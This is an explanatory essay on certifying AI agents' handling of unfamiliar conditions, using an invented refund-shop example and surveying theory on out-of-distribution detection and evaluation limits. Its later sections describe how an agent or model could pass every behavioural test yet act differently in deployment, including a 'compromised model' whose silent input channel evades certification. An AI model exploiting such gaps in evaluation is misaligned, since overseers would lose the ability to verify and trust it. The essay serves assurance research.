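# Certifying that an AI agent knows its limits: detecting unfamiliar conditions and failing safely

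## What has to be shown

An AI agent is a system that observes, decides and acts over many steps. A program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund is an agent, and so is a warehouse robot. Developers rarely write rules for every situation an agent will meet. Instead, they train a model on recorded examples or in a simulator, and the agent acts on the model's predictions. These predictions tend to be good in situations that training covered well and can be badly wrong elsewhere. Certifying that an agent knows its limits means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that some part of the system detects when the predictions no longer hold and that no serious harm follows.

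### How an agent comes to meet unfamiliar conditions

Most agents stop learning once they are released. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and trace it from the backgammon program TD-Gammon to learned controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. The model stays fixed while parts wear out, prices change, and customers make new kinds of requests. A robot trained in simulation faces unfamiliar conditions from the start, because real friction, masses and camera images differ slightly from the simulated ones.

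As a remedy, Behdin and colleagues propose letting deployed agents keep learning. They point to Cursor Tab, a code-completion system whose developers need only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. This may well narrow the gap between training and use, but it makes certification difficult in another way, because evidence about one version does not automatically apply to a version released later the same day.

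An agent's *operating conditions* are the stated range of inputs, tools, users and surroundings that a claim about the agent covers. A *deployment residual* is any difference between the conditions developers built and tested the agent for and the conditions it meets in use.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed recognising unfamiliar conditions and responding safely among five practical research problems about accidents. Their example was a cleaning robot whose strategies for an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. They worried most about silent errors, such as when a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones and often reports high confidence in its wrong transcriptions. They described the problem as training a model on one distribution of cases, *p*₀, and using it on another, *p*\*, usually with few or no correct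 answers available from *p*\*. They wanted a model that often performs well on *p*\*, detects when it is performing badly, and ideally responds by acting conservatively or asking a person. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included the same problem in its list of safety problems for agents.

### A running example

The running example, including its numbers, is invented. An online shop uses an agent to decide refund requests. The agent handles 100,000 requests a month, of which 100 fall outside its operating conditions, for example because they concern kinds of purchase the shop never meant it to judge. The agent pays approved refunds at once, and the shop cannot recover a refund paid by mistake. Models do make this kind of error in tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models through simulated customer-service work, and incorrect charges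 and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

The proportions matter. If the agent decides every ordinary request correctly and every one of the 100 others wrongly, its success rate is 99.9%.

### Four deployment residuals

**New kinds of input.** The shop starts selling concert tickets, and customers ask for refunds on cancelled shows. These requests are *out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning they come from a different source than the training data. A single request may look odd enough for a monitor to catch.

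**Changed frequencies of known inputs.** Each request is familiar, but the mix has changed. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of multilingual tool calling in which an agent built on GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of cases with English instructions and 28.5% with Chinese ones. (In the Chinese failures, the agent typically understood the request but filled in a form field in Chinese where the software expected English.) If the Chinese share of the traffic rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 15% to 21%, although the agent is as good at each language as before. This change can be detected only by counting over many requests.

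**Changed behaviour of tools or surroundings.** A payment service might begin to time out after it has sent the money. If the agent reads the timeout as a failure and tries again, the customer receives two refunds. Liu and colleagues say that timeouts and incomplete responses are typical of real use but missing from idealised training. The agent can also cause the change. Behdin and colleagues describe a ride-hailing system at Lyft in which each match between a driver and a rider moved the driver, which changed the choices available for the next match. Similarly, fraudsters might learn from a refund agent's decisions which wording gets them a refund.

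**The task can change.** The shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30. A request on day 45 looks the same as it did last month, but the correct answer has changed from yes to no. Examining the incoming requests won't reveal this, so somebody has to tell the agent or the people who run it.

The literature sorts these changes differently, by whether the correct answers change. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. A changed language mix is a covariate shift, and so are the concert tickets if the old refund rules apply to them. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, contrast this with *semantic shift*, in which existing answers change or new ones appear. They consider semantic shift the graver threat because it invalidates the rules the system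 learned. Assuming covariate shift lets an engineer reuse old evidence by giving more weight to the cases that have become common. But Amodei and colleagues called this assumption untestable, which is a serious defect for safety. Checking it would require the correct answers from deployment, which the engineer lacks.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The agent copes with unfamiliar conditions" can mean that the agent, or a *monitor* that watches the agent or its inputs, detects the change; that after an alarm the system shows *graceful degradation*, losing performance gradually and without serious harm; or that the agent performs well despite the change. The 2016 formulation contains all three, with the safe response in parentheses. Each needs its own evidence, because any one can be true while the other two are false. Three invented incidents at the refund desk illustrate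 this. A new kind of request, for refunds on purchases made with gift cards, sets off each one.

Even perfect detection prevents nothing if the alarm doesn't stop the agent in time. For example, a monitor might flag every gift-card request in a log that staff read on Mondays, while the agent wrongly pays every one.

In another version the engineers have tested the *fallback*, which is what the system does after an alarm: stopping, undoing, handing over or running a simpler controller. They trigger the alarm by hand at 500 points in the process, and each time the agent freezes the payment and passes the case to a clerk. The claim about degradation holds, because it covers only what happens *after* an alarm. But the monitor raises no alarm on gift cards, so the fallback never runs and the wrong refunds go out.

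An agent that has never seen a gift card, and has no monitor or fallback, may still decide all the new requests correctly because the rules for card payments happen to carry over. The shop can't tell from this result what will happen at the next change.

Flehmig and colleagues note that a detector which flags covariate shift can produce many false positives, because it raises alarms on inputs that a robust system should handle correctly. An operator cannot tell from a novelty alarm alone whether the agent has failed or adapted. A certificate therefore has to state what its monitor is meant to detect, and there are at least three candidates. The monitor could detect requests that fall outside the written operating conditions, requests that are out-of-distribution relative to the training data, or requests that cause *model breakdown*, the point at which the agent's learned predictions are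 too wrong to act on. The gift-card requests in the last incident were outside the training data but caused no breakdown. Conversely, a timeout that leads to a double payment can mislead the agent on an ordinary request.

Once the target is fixed, two error rates measure how well the monitor works. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of ordinary cases on which it raises an alarm, and the *missed-detection rate* is the share of unfamiliar or failing cases on which it raises none. If it flags 90 of the shop's 100 outside requests, the missed-detection rate is 10%.

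Researchers also differ somewhat on how to score *abstention*, which is declining to answer or act where the answer may be wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a system's behaviour as successful and reliable when it detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person. Flehmig and colleagues measure reliability by the share of tasks correctly executed, so a refund left for a clerk presumably counts as a failure. The first convention seems right for a payment that nobody can reverse. But an agent that hands over all 100,000 requests never pays a wrong refund either, so a certificate that gives credit for abstention must also report how often the agent abstains.

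### Calibration and discrimination

Many systems use the agent's own confidence to decide when to abstain, and that confidence can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. With perfect calibration, 80% of the cases given 80% confidence succeed. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

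If the earlier agent, which gets 99,900 ordinary requests right and the other 100 wrong, reports 99.9% confidence on every request, it is perfectly calibrated, since 99.9% of its decisions are correct. But its AUROC is 0.5. No confidence threshold will help the shop, because any threshold would hand over either all of the requests or none.

A second agent could make the same decisions but report 60% confidence on the ordinary requests and 50% on the others. It would be badly calibrated, off by about 40 percentage points, but its AUROC would be 1, and a threshold of 55% would send exactly the right 100 cases to a clerk.

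A combined score can hide the difference. Rabanser and colleagues also use the Brier score, here 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which rewards both calibration and discrimination. On these invented numbers it is 0.999 for the first agent and about 0.84 for the second, so the agent whose confidence is useless as an alarm scores higher. When failures are this rare, discrimination needs to be reported separately. Real systems can also improve on one property without improving on the other. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models that Rabanser and colleagues tested. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant work, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

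### What a certificate consists of

A *certificate* consists of a claim with a stated scope, the evidence for it, and the assumptions that connect the two. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, rejects the claim "Our agent is safe" before looking at any records, because it doesn't specify a policy and version, the actions and period covered, records obtainable from named writers, or a rule for reaching a verdict. A claim that could pass is "In November, version 3 of the refund agent, applying version 7 of the refund policy, paid no refund on a request outside the agent's operating conditions, as judged by comparing the bank's payment log with the shop's order records."

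Such a claim is useful because it can turn out false. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) similarly propose a certificate for bank agents in which a claim about the agent's domain fails if the agent keeps operating after leaving that domain. The claim must also apply to one particular system. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" that ties the evidence to a single version of the agent, and Pan and colleagues treat evidence as valid only while the conditions behind it have not materially changed.

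The assumptions are the easiest part to leave out. Zhao lists transfer to a new deployment among the things an evaluation claim cannot establish, however good the records. Anyone who relies on last month's evaluation to trust an agent with next month's refunds must therefore add a *bridge assumption*, which links what was observed in evaluation to what will happen in deployment. How much has to be assumed depends on the kind of evidence.

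A proof covers every case within a mathematical description of the system. The shop's engineers might prove, from the payment code, that no refund above €200 leaves the account without a clerk's approval. That would hold for the 100 outside requests as well as the rest, provided the description is accurate and every payment passes through that code. It would not show whether a refund of €150 was deserved. Proofs about the learned part of a system are much harder to obtain. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues cited the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but added that such verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning.

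A statistical guarantee bounds how often something goes wrong. Suppose the shop draws 3,000 of last month's requests at random and finds that the agent decided every one correctly. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass that check only about 5% of the time, so the shop can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 0.1%. The bridge assumption is that next month's requests will resemble last month's, and a deployment residual breaches that assumption. Even if the assumption holds, an error rate of 0.1% on 100,000 requests a month means 100 wrong decisions, which could include every request outside the agent's operating conditions.

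If the engineers write 3,000 requests themselves and the agent decides them all correctly, that result doesn't establish a bound on the agent's error rate, because nobody knows how the written requests relate to the real ones. But the engineers can include 500 gift-card and concert-ticket cases, whereas the random sample would contain about three requests from outside the operating conditions, so the written requests may well be more informative about the cases that cost the shop money.

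## Which assumptions no certificate can do without

The refund shop might ask its engineers to certify, without a bridge assumption, that the monitor will detect every request unlike those the agent learned from, whatever requests arrive next month. No amount of training data can support this claim. A small example shows why, and researchers have proved versions of the same argument for detectors, for learning under shift, and for agents.

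### Two worlds with the same records

The engineers train a monitor on 10,000 past requests, none of which involves a gift card. Two different situations could have produced these same records. The shop may routinely handle gift cards, and the export left out that payment type. Or a different company may issue the cards, in which case the agent has no authority over them.

The records are the same in both worlds, so the monitor is too. If it always flags gift-card requests, its false-alarm rate on them is 100% in the first world. If it never flags them, its missed-detection rate on them is 100% in the second. If it flags them at random with probability *q*, the false-alarm rate in the first world is *q* and the missed-detection rate in the second is 1 − *q*, so at least one of the two is 50% or higher. More records from the same export or a larger network wouldn't help, because nothing in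 the records distinguishes the two worlds. Someone who knows who issues the gift cards could settle which world is the real one, but that information comes from outside the training data.

### When a detector can be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which detection problems an algorithm can learn to solve from ordinary inputs alone. After training, the algorithm's detector must tell ordinary inputs from out-of-distribution ones when the two are mixed in unknown proportions. They call detection *learnable* for a collection of possible situations if a single algorithm, given more and more ordinary inputs, approaches the lowest error its family of detectors allows in every situation, at a rate that holds for all of them.

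Every learnable collection has to meet a condition. Write *R*in for a detector's error on ordinary inputs, *R*out for its error on out-of-distribution inputs, and α for the share of out-of-distribution inputs in the mixture. For every situation and every α, it must be true that

min [(1 − α) *R*in + α *R*out] = (1 − α) min *R*in + α min *R*out,

where each minimum (strictly, each infimum) runs over the whole family of detectors. On the right, one detector may do best on ordinary inputs and another on the rest. The left side allows only one detector for both, so the two sides agree only if a single detector can come as close as one likes to the best result on each.

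This condition fails when ordinary and outside requests overlap. Suppose half of the ordinary requests and half of the outside ones consist of the same sentence, "My order arrived damaged." A detector that never raises an alarm makes no errors on ordinary requests, and one that always raises an alarm makes none on outside requests, so the right side is zero. But a single detector must either flag the sentence or let it pass, and in an even mixture of ordinary and outside requests, either choice gets a quarter of all requests wrong. Because a collection of all possible situations includes overlaps like this one, Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable for it unless every detector in the family separates ordinary from unfamiliar inputs in the same way.

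It is also not enough to assume that the two kinds of input never coincide. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility theorem for the collection of all such situations. It applies to families of detectors with finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that a family can label in every possible combination. The theorem also requires that, for each input, at least one detector in the family flags it, and that there is no limit to how many inputs a detector can accept. Finite VC dimension normally makes learning from labelled examples possible, and common neural networks have it. Similar theorems hold when AUROC replaces error as the measure.

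Suppose a shop lists a million products. Ordinary requests come evenly from one half of them and outside requests from the other half, and the product numbers give no hint about which half a product belongs to. Then 10,000 records of ordinary requests cover at most 2% of the ordinary products. A monitor that accepts only recorded products flags at least 98% of ordinary requests, while one that accepts every product misses all outside requests. To lower the first monitor's false-alarm rate to 10%, the shop needs about 1.15 million records, or ten times as many if the catalogue is ten times as large.

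Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universally working detection algorithm, but they also found collections that escape the theorems:

- **A finite number of possible inputs.** The family of detectors must be rich enough to contain almost every pattern of accepting and flagging. That is feasible for a million product numbers. It is useless for free text, since there are more than 10^141 strings of 100 letters.
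- **A finite number of possible ordinary distributions.** For each one, a single detector must be close to the best on ordinary inputs and also against every out-of-distribution source in the collection.
- **A known territory.** Ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs together cover it, nowhere too thinly or too densely, and a sufficiently simple family contains a perfect detector. A gap in the ordinary data then has to be unfamiliar territory.
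- **A minimum distance between the two kinds.** Photographs and handwritten digits are an example. When both kinds are everyday photographs, they may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detection can succeed.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of *uniform* learnability, which requires one sample size to suffice for every situation. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm still stops and reaches the requested accuracy with the requested probability, but the number of records it needs may depend on the situation. Any sample size fixed in advance is too small for a large enough catalogue, so detection is not uniformly learnable when the catalogue's size is unknown. But the algorithm can keep collecting records until they cover nearly all of the ordinary requests, which makes detection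 non-uniformly learnable.

Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm can tell when to stop without ever receiving an outside request. It considers every situation in the collection that is compatible with the records so far, and accepts an input only if the out-of-distribution source could not produce it in any of those situations. If the true situation belongs to the collection, the resulting detector misses no outside requests. Its only errors are false alarms, which the algorithm can measure on fresh ordinary records. If the shop knows that outside requests differ from all ordinary ones by more than a distance τ, the algorithm can simply accept whatever lies within τ of a recorded request.

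Their results depend on what the collection assumes:

| Assumption about the collection | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The two kinds of input never coincide | No | No |
| They lie more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only with a further assumption, such as a known limit on how widely ordinary inputs spread |
| They never coincide, and the density of one kind changes no faster than a known rate (Hölder continuity) | Yes | Only with a further assumption, such as the same limit |
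| They never coincide, and ordinary inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and ordinary inputs also have a density, so they cannot pile up on the region's edge | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with the limit |

The first row is a stronger negative result than Fang and colleagues had proved, and it refutes one of their conjectures about when detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learning rule keeps its expected error below α(1 − α) in every situation of this kind. At the refund desk α is 0.001, so this bound is 0.000999, or 99.9 wrong verdicts per 100,000 requests. A monitor that never raises an alarm gets 100 wrong, so in the worst case training prevents at most 0.1 wrong verdicts a month.

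These results cover the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the situation. Detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks, where there is no adversary. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmark data may have convenient properties, such as a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A certificate for the refund desk would need an argument that refund requests have these properties too.

That is hard to check because the distance τ depends partly on outside requests, which the training records lack, and on how the engineers describe a request. If the monitor reads only the price and the days since delivery, a €40 gift-card purchase on day 10 looks identical to a €40 card purchase on day 10, so the distance between them is zero. Adding the payment method separates the two, but it may not help with the next unfamiliar kind of request. The engineers can collect outside requests and measure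 the distance, but this supports the assumption only for the kinds they thought to collect.

### Learning under an arbitrary shift

Perhaps the shop could do without detection if the agent decided unfamiliar requests correctly anyway. The two-world argument applies here as well. Suppose the shop refunds tickets for cancelled concerts in one world and refuses in the other, and no concert ticket appears in the training records. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because the correct answer to each request never changes. The records still don't reveal that answer. (Some learning methods avoid guessing by abstaining on such cases.)

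In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that assuming covariate shift does not remove the need to assume also that the training and deployment inputs have similar distributions and that some classifier in the learner's family does well on both. They also showed that reweighting training cases to match the deployment inputs can improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the data available to the learner.

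Stronger assumptions make learning possible, but it can still require many samples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David and Urner showed that the total number of samples needed can grow without bound as the set of possible inputs grows, even if a small family contains a perfect classifier for deployment and the training and deployment distributions are closely related. They also describe settings in which most of the samples can be unlabeled deployment inputs. The refund shop has many of these, but only once the agent is in use or running alongside the clerks.

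On the positive side, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution will perform well on another. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides, writes out a bound from this line of work. With high probability, the learned classifier's deployment error is at most the sum of

- the lowest error that the family can reach on the training distribution,
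- a sampling term that shrinks as the training set grows,
- the average difference between the correct answers in training and in deployment, and
- the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs.

For the multilingual agent of the previous section, the Chinese share of requests rose from 10% to 50%, so the distance is 0.4. If its 15% error rate was the best its family allowed, the training set was huge, and the correct answers stayed the same, the bound permits an error rate of 55%, although the real one rose to only 21%. A certificate stating 55% would be true but not much help to the shop. The shop can check the distance by counting languages in the incoming requests, but the requests don't show whether the correct answers have stayed the same.

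### Agents and the histories an evaluation never reaches

An agent's next action can depend on its whole *history*, meaning everything that has happened so far in the episode. If a refund takes 20 tool calls and each can return one of ten responses, there are 10^20 possible histories, and an evaluation covers very few of them.

Shuo Liu (2026), in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, applies the two-world argument to this case. An evaluator runs the agent, reads the transcripts, and decides whether the risk in deployment is within a given limit. Suppose deployment contains bad histories that the evaluation never reaches, and nothing rules out that agents behave differently there. Then a safe policy and an unsafe one can act alike on every history the evaluation can reach and differ on the bad ones. Their transcripts follow the same probability distribution,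 so any decision rule based on them passes both policies equally often.

This can happen through an ordinary oversight. Suppose the payment service on the shop's test bench always answers promptly. After a timeout, one version of the refund agent asks the bank whether the money has gone out, while another retries at once and pays twice. The two versions produce the same transcripts on the test bench because timeouts never occur there.

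Liu shows that if the evaluation reaches *B* with a small probability ε in each episode, detecting the difference with any fixed reliability takes on the order of 1/ε episodes. The chance that *m* independent episodes all miss *B* is (1 − ε)^*m*, which for ε = 0.001 is still 37% after 1,000 episodes. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar threshold. When the number of trials times ε is of order one, testing from outside leaves the answer underdetermined, even if the evaluator chooses each test based on earlier results.

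The rate that matters is how often the *evaluation* reaches *B*. Engineers can raise it by making the test service time out on purpose, but only if they know where to look. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that safety is undecidable for general agents. It also argues that a procedure that consistently produces dangerous inputs of total probability ε must already contain about log₂(1/ε) bits of knowledge about where the agent misbehaves, which is about 10 bits for ε = 0.001. Engineers who have dealt with payment timeouts have this knowledge about them, but not about faults that no one has imagined.

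The theorem depends on which policies count as possible. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related result and makes this dependence explicit by assuming a set of hypotheses rich enough to include some that agree throughout the evaluation and diverge outside it. For a particular agent, good behavior in thousands of tests may well make terrible behavior elsewhere unlikely. But anyone who claims this needs a reason, perhaps something about how the developers built the agent, and the certificate has to state that reason as an assumption. *The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise defends evaluations as useful but argues that they need supporting assumptions.

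### The bridge assumptions

Liu accepts that behavioural tests, logs and red-team transcripts are useful for debugging and for estimating risk on the distribution tested. They can certify an agent for deployment only when combined with a bridge assumption. Liu names support expansion, structural restrictions and trusted non-behavioural evidence, and allows for others.

**Support expansion** means extending the evaluation to cover the histories that will occur in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) say that most pre-release evaluations cover too little, are unrepresentative, and are generally recognisable as tests. They study simulated deployment as a remedy. The refund shop could replay last month's requests against a payment service that fails as often as the real one. This assumes that the simulation matches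 next month's conditions, which the shop can check against the real logs only after release.

**Structural restrictions** limit what the agent can do. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) analyses components that check a tool-using agent's actions before they take effect. It covers rules whose violations always become definite at some finite step, which a component can block without causing another violation. Counters that only go up, one for each customer or order, are enough to enforce the caps, quotas and rate limits in common use. A counter that permits one refund per order would stop the double payment in every sequence of actions, including those nobody tested. This assumes that the counter works and that every payment passes through it, and engineers can check both by reading the code and the access rights.

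A counter can't determine whether the goods were damaged. For a rule that depends on this, the component needs a learned judge, which has its own false-alarm and missed-detection rates. Both rates are specific to a particular distribution of histories and actions, so the shop again needs a reason to think next month's distribution will be similar.

**Trusted non-behavioural evidence** concerns how the agent computes its decisions, for example what its code, weights or training records show.

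### Does a certificate have to look inside the model?

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, preprint, August 2026) argues that tests of a model's predictions on certification data cannot detect one class of failure. The proof uses two models and an input channel that is always zero in the certification data. The reliable model ignores the channel. The compromised model is identical except that it gives the channel some weight. That weight has no effect while the channel is zero, so both models make the same predictions on the certification data, with the same accuracy, calibration and confidence. In deployment the channel becomes nonzero and the compromised model starts making mistakes. Any test computed from the certification inputs, labels and predictions flags both models equally often, so it does no better than chance at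 telling them apart.

The proof is sound, and it uses the gift-card argument with a silent channel in place of the gift card. It shows that such a pair exists, but Shakhovska and colleagues make no claim about what deployed models typically contain. In their introduction, they go further and claim that a monitor that sees only predictions can do no better than chance when such a failure occurs, which the theorem doesn't support. As they explain later, the theorem covers what one can certify before the shift occurs, not detectors that observe deployment data. If the compromised model began to refuse every refund once the channel switched on, a daily count of refusals would reveal the problem.

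Their second theorem lets the channel vary slightly in the certification data. In a numerical check, the two models' coverage (the share of cases in which the model's set of candidate answers contains the right one) differed by less than 0.005 for channel strengths up to 0.1, while their structural measure differed by about 0.4 throughout. Tens of thousands of cases would usually be enough to reveal a coverage difference of just under 0.005. Predictions can therefore still provide evidence about a nearly silent channel, but only with many cases, much as in Liu's result for rare histories.

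The proposed remedy also assumes that someone knows beforehand how sensitive the model should be to each input. Shakhovska and colleagues compare the model's sensitivities with a reference profile, and in the proof the reliable model scores perfectly against it. If the silent channel were a smoke sensor, however, the model that ignored it would be the dangerous one. Inspecting the internals of two models reveals that they differ, but deciding which is safer requires knowing what the channel will mean in deployment.

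The experiments support a more modest conclusion, that there is reason to collect evidence from both predictions and explanations. Across several kinds of classifier, certificates based on predictions failed when the data drifted, while certificates based on explanations failed when data were scarce or the model had been compressed. The most striking figures come from a monitor that uses only the incoming inputs, without labels or explanations. On texts about climate, its warnings tracked the deployment error up to six years ahead with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order throughout), and using it to decide when to abstain cut errors by 28%. These figures favour monitoring inputs during use, but do little to show that a certificate must include explanations. None of the systems tested were agents that act over many steps.

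If the shop rents its model through a vendor's interface, it can't inspect the weights. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits at the vendor, weights held in escrow, or agreements with outside evaluators. The shop would then have to trust the auditor's report, which is also an assumption, but people know how to investigate it.

### Conditional claims

All these theorems concern claims about every deployment in some large collection. They rule out a certificate that the refund monitor detects every unfamiliar condition, but still allow one that it flags every request whose payment type is missing from an approved list, provided the order system records payment types correctly.

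*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate's scope by the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the components are connected. The certificate no longer applies once any of these changes.

Researchers can test a conditional guarantee in a setting where they know the true risk. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) does this on a 7 × 7 grid with a forbidden block in the middle. The method uses only logged episodes to build a shield, a component that restricts the agent's moves, and to compute an upper bound on the risk of entering the block. The authors know the grid's exact transition probabilities, so they can compare this bound with the true worst-case risk. For one shield, the bound fell from 0.189 with 3,000 logged episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. The guarantee depends on the *Markov assumption*,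 that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, which the authors test in a separate experiment. At the refund desk, this assumption would fail if the recorded state left out a timeout that occurred two steps earlier. Engineers could add the timeout to the state, but they couldn't check the result in the same way because they don't know the true probabilities.

Some assumptions can only be checked once the agent is in use. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) study software components whose correctness proofs depend on how their surroundings behave. Nobody can confirm that behavior until the surroundings are fixed, so they add a monitor that checks the assumptions at run time. They also verify beforehand that its alarms would correspond to real violations, because intervening software may change the format of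 what the component receives. The refund shop could similarly raise an alarm whenever the payment service returns a response that its documentation doesn't list. That alarm would miss a change such as the shortened refund period, but clerks who know the new rule could catch it by deciding a sample of the cases again.

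## Choosing a learning method with a proven guarantee of abstaining

The refund shop's engineers cannot tell from last month's records alone which of next month's requests will be unfamiliar. The theorems behind that conclusion do not rule out a learner that may abstain and that gets some information from deployment, such as a clerk's answers or a sample of the incoming requests. Researchers have proved guarantees for several such learners, most of which compare the rules that fit the records and abstain where those rules disagree.

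### Answering only what the evidence settles

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learning problem called KWIK. The learner starts with a family of candidate rules that contains the true one. An adversary chooses inputs one at a time, and for each input the learner must either predict the output or reply "I don't know". The run fails if any prediction misses the true value by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. After each "I don't know", the learner observes the correct output, possibly with noise. The learner may reply "I don't know" only a limited number of times, however many inputs arrive.

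In one example, an agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three routes. Each stretch of road has a known vector of three numbers, and its cost is the sum of those numbers weighted by *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃. The agent doesn't know the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0, but it observes the cost of every stretch it crosses. All three routes include four stretches with the vector [1,1,1]. The top route adds two stretches with [0,0,1], the middle route adds one with [1,0,0], and the bottom route adds one with [0,1,1] and one with [0,0,0].

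1. The agent takes the middle route because it has the fewest stretches. It observes that [1,1,1] costs 3 and [1,0,0] costs 1, so the route costs 13.
2. It can now work out the bottom route without going there. Since [0,1,1] equals [1,1,1] minus [1,0,0], that stretch must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The stretch with [0,0,0] costs nothing, so the total is 14.
3. No combination of the observed vectors gives [0,0,1], so the cost of the top route could be anything. The learner's reply is "I don't know". The agent provisionally assumes a cost of zero and tries the route.
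4. It observes that [0,0,1] does cost 0. The three vectors together determine all the weights, and the top route turns out to be the cheapest, at 12.

An agent that acts on its best guess can miss this. After the first trip, the weights 1, 1 and 1 fit everything it has seen. They give an estimate of 14 for the top route, so the agent would take the middle one forever.

For vectors of length *d*, the learner replies "I don't know" at most *d* times, because each time it adds a vector that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones. Here *d* is 3, so the agent takes a needlessly expensive route at most three times. Trying an unknown route is a reasonable way to learn its cost, but a refund agent shouldn't pay doubtful claims to find out whether they were valid. It would need to get the answer from a clerk, much as some agents ask a mentor for help.

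The same approach works for any finite family of rules if there is no noise. The learner keeps a list of the rules that fit all the answers so far and predicts only when those rules all agree. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With 10 patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Each time the owner says "I don't know", the outcome rules out at least one pair, so the owner needs to say it at most 89 times to be able to predict what will happen with any of the 1,024 possible groups.

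Because the adversary may choose any inputs in any order, the guarantee covers every covariate shift, including one that fraudsters cause deliberately. It assumes that the true rule belongs to the family and stays the same. If the shop shortens its refund period after the learner has settled on the old one, the learner will keep applying the old one without being corrected, since it receives correct answers only after an "I don't know". Li and colleagues left the case of a true rule outside the family as an open problem. The shop could check the assumption for a written refund policy, but it would then have little need to learn the rule. For a judgement such as whether a photo shows real damage, nobody can list a family and be sure that it contains the right rule.

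A learner that must never be wrong may also have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a refund is due only if certain conditions hold, and the learner has to find out which of *n* yes-or-no conditions matter. A learner that may make mistakes can answer "no" when in doubt and will make at most *n* + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) "I don't know" replies. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" replies. Noise increases the number of replies needed. To learn how often the payment service times out, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the learner may have to reply "I don't know" 738 times, according to the bound of (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) for estimating a single probability.

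### Rejecting the requests that the records cannot settle

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, replaced the clerk's answers with a sample of deployment inputs. Their learner receives *n* labelled examples from the training distribution *P* and *n* unlabelled ones from the deployment distribution *Q*. It returns a classifier *h* and a set *S* of inputs on which *h* will answer, and it rejects everything else. The learner *PQ-learns* a family of rules if, for every *P*, every *Q* and every true rule in the family, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ once *n* is large enough:

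(share of inputs from *P* that it rejects) + (share of inputs from *Q* that it accepts and gets wrong) ≤ ε.

The required *n* may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ, and so may the running time.

The definition limits rejections on training inputs because no useful limit can hold for deployment in general. If every request next month concerns gift cards, rejecting them all may be correct. But a limit does hold for familiar inputs, which are those at most Λ times as common in deployment as in training. The share of deployment inputs that are both familiar and rejected is at most Λ times the learner's rejection rate on *P*. When the Chinese share of the requests rises from 10% to 50%, no request becomes more than five times as common, so a learner that rejects 1% of training requests would reject at most 5% of the new mix.

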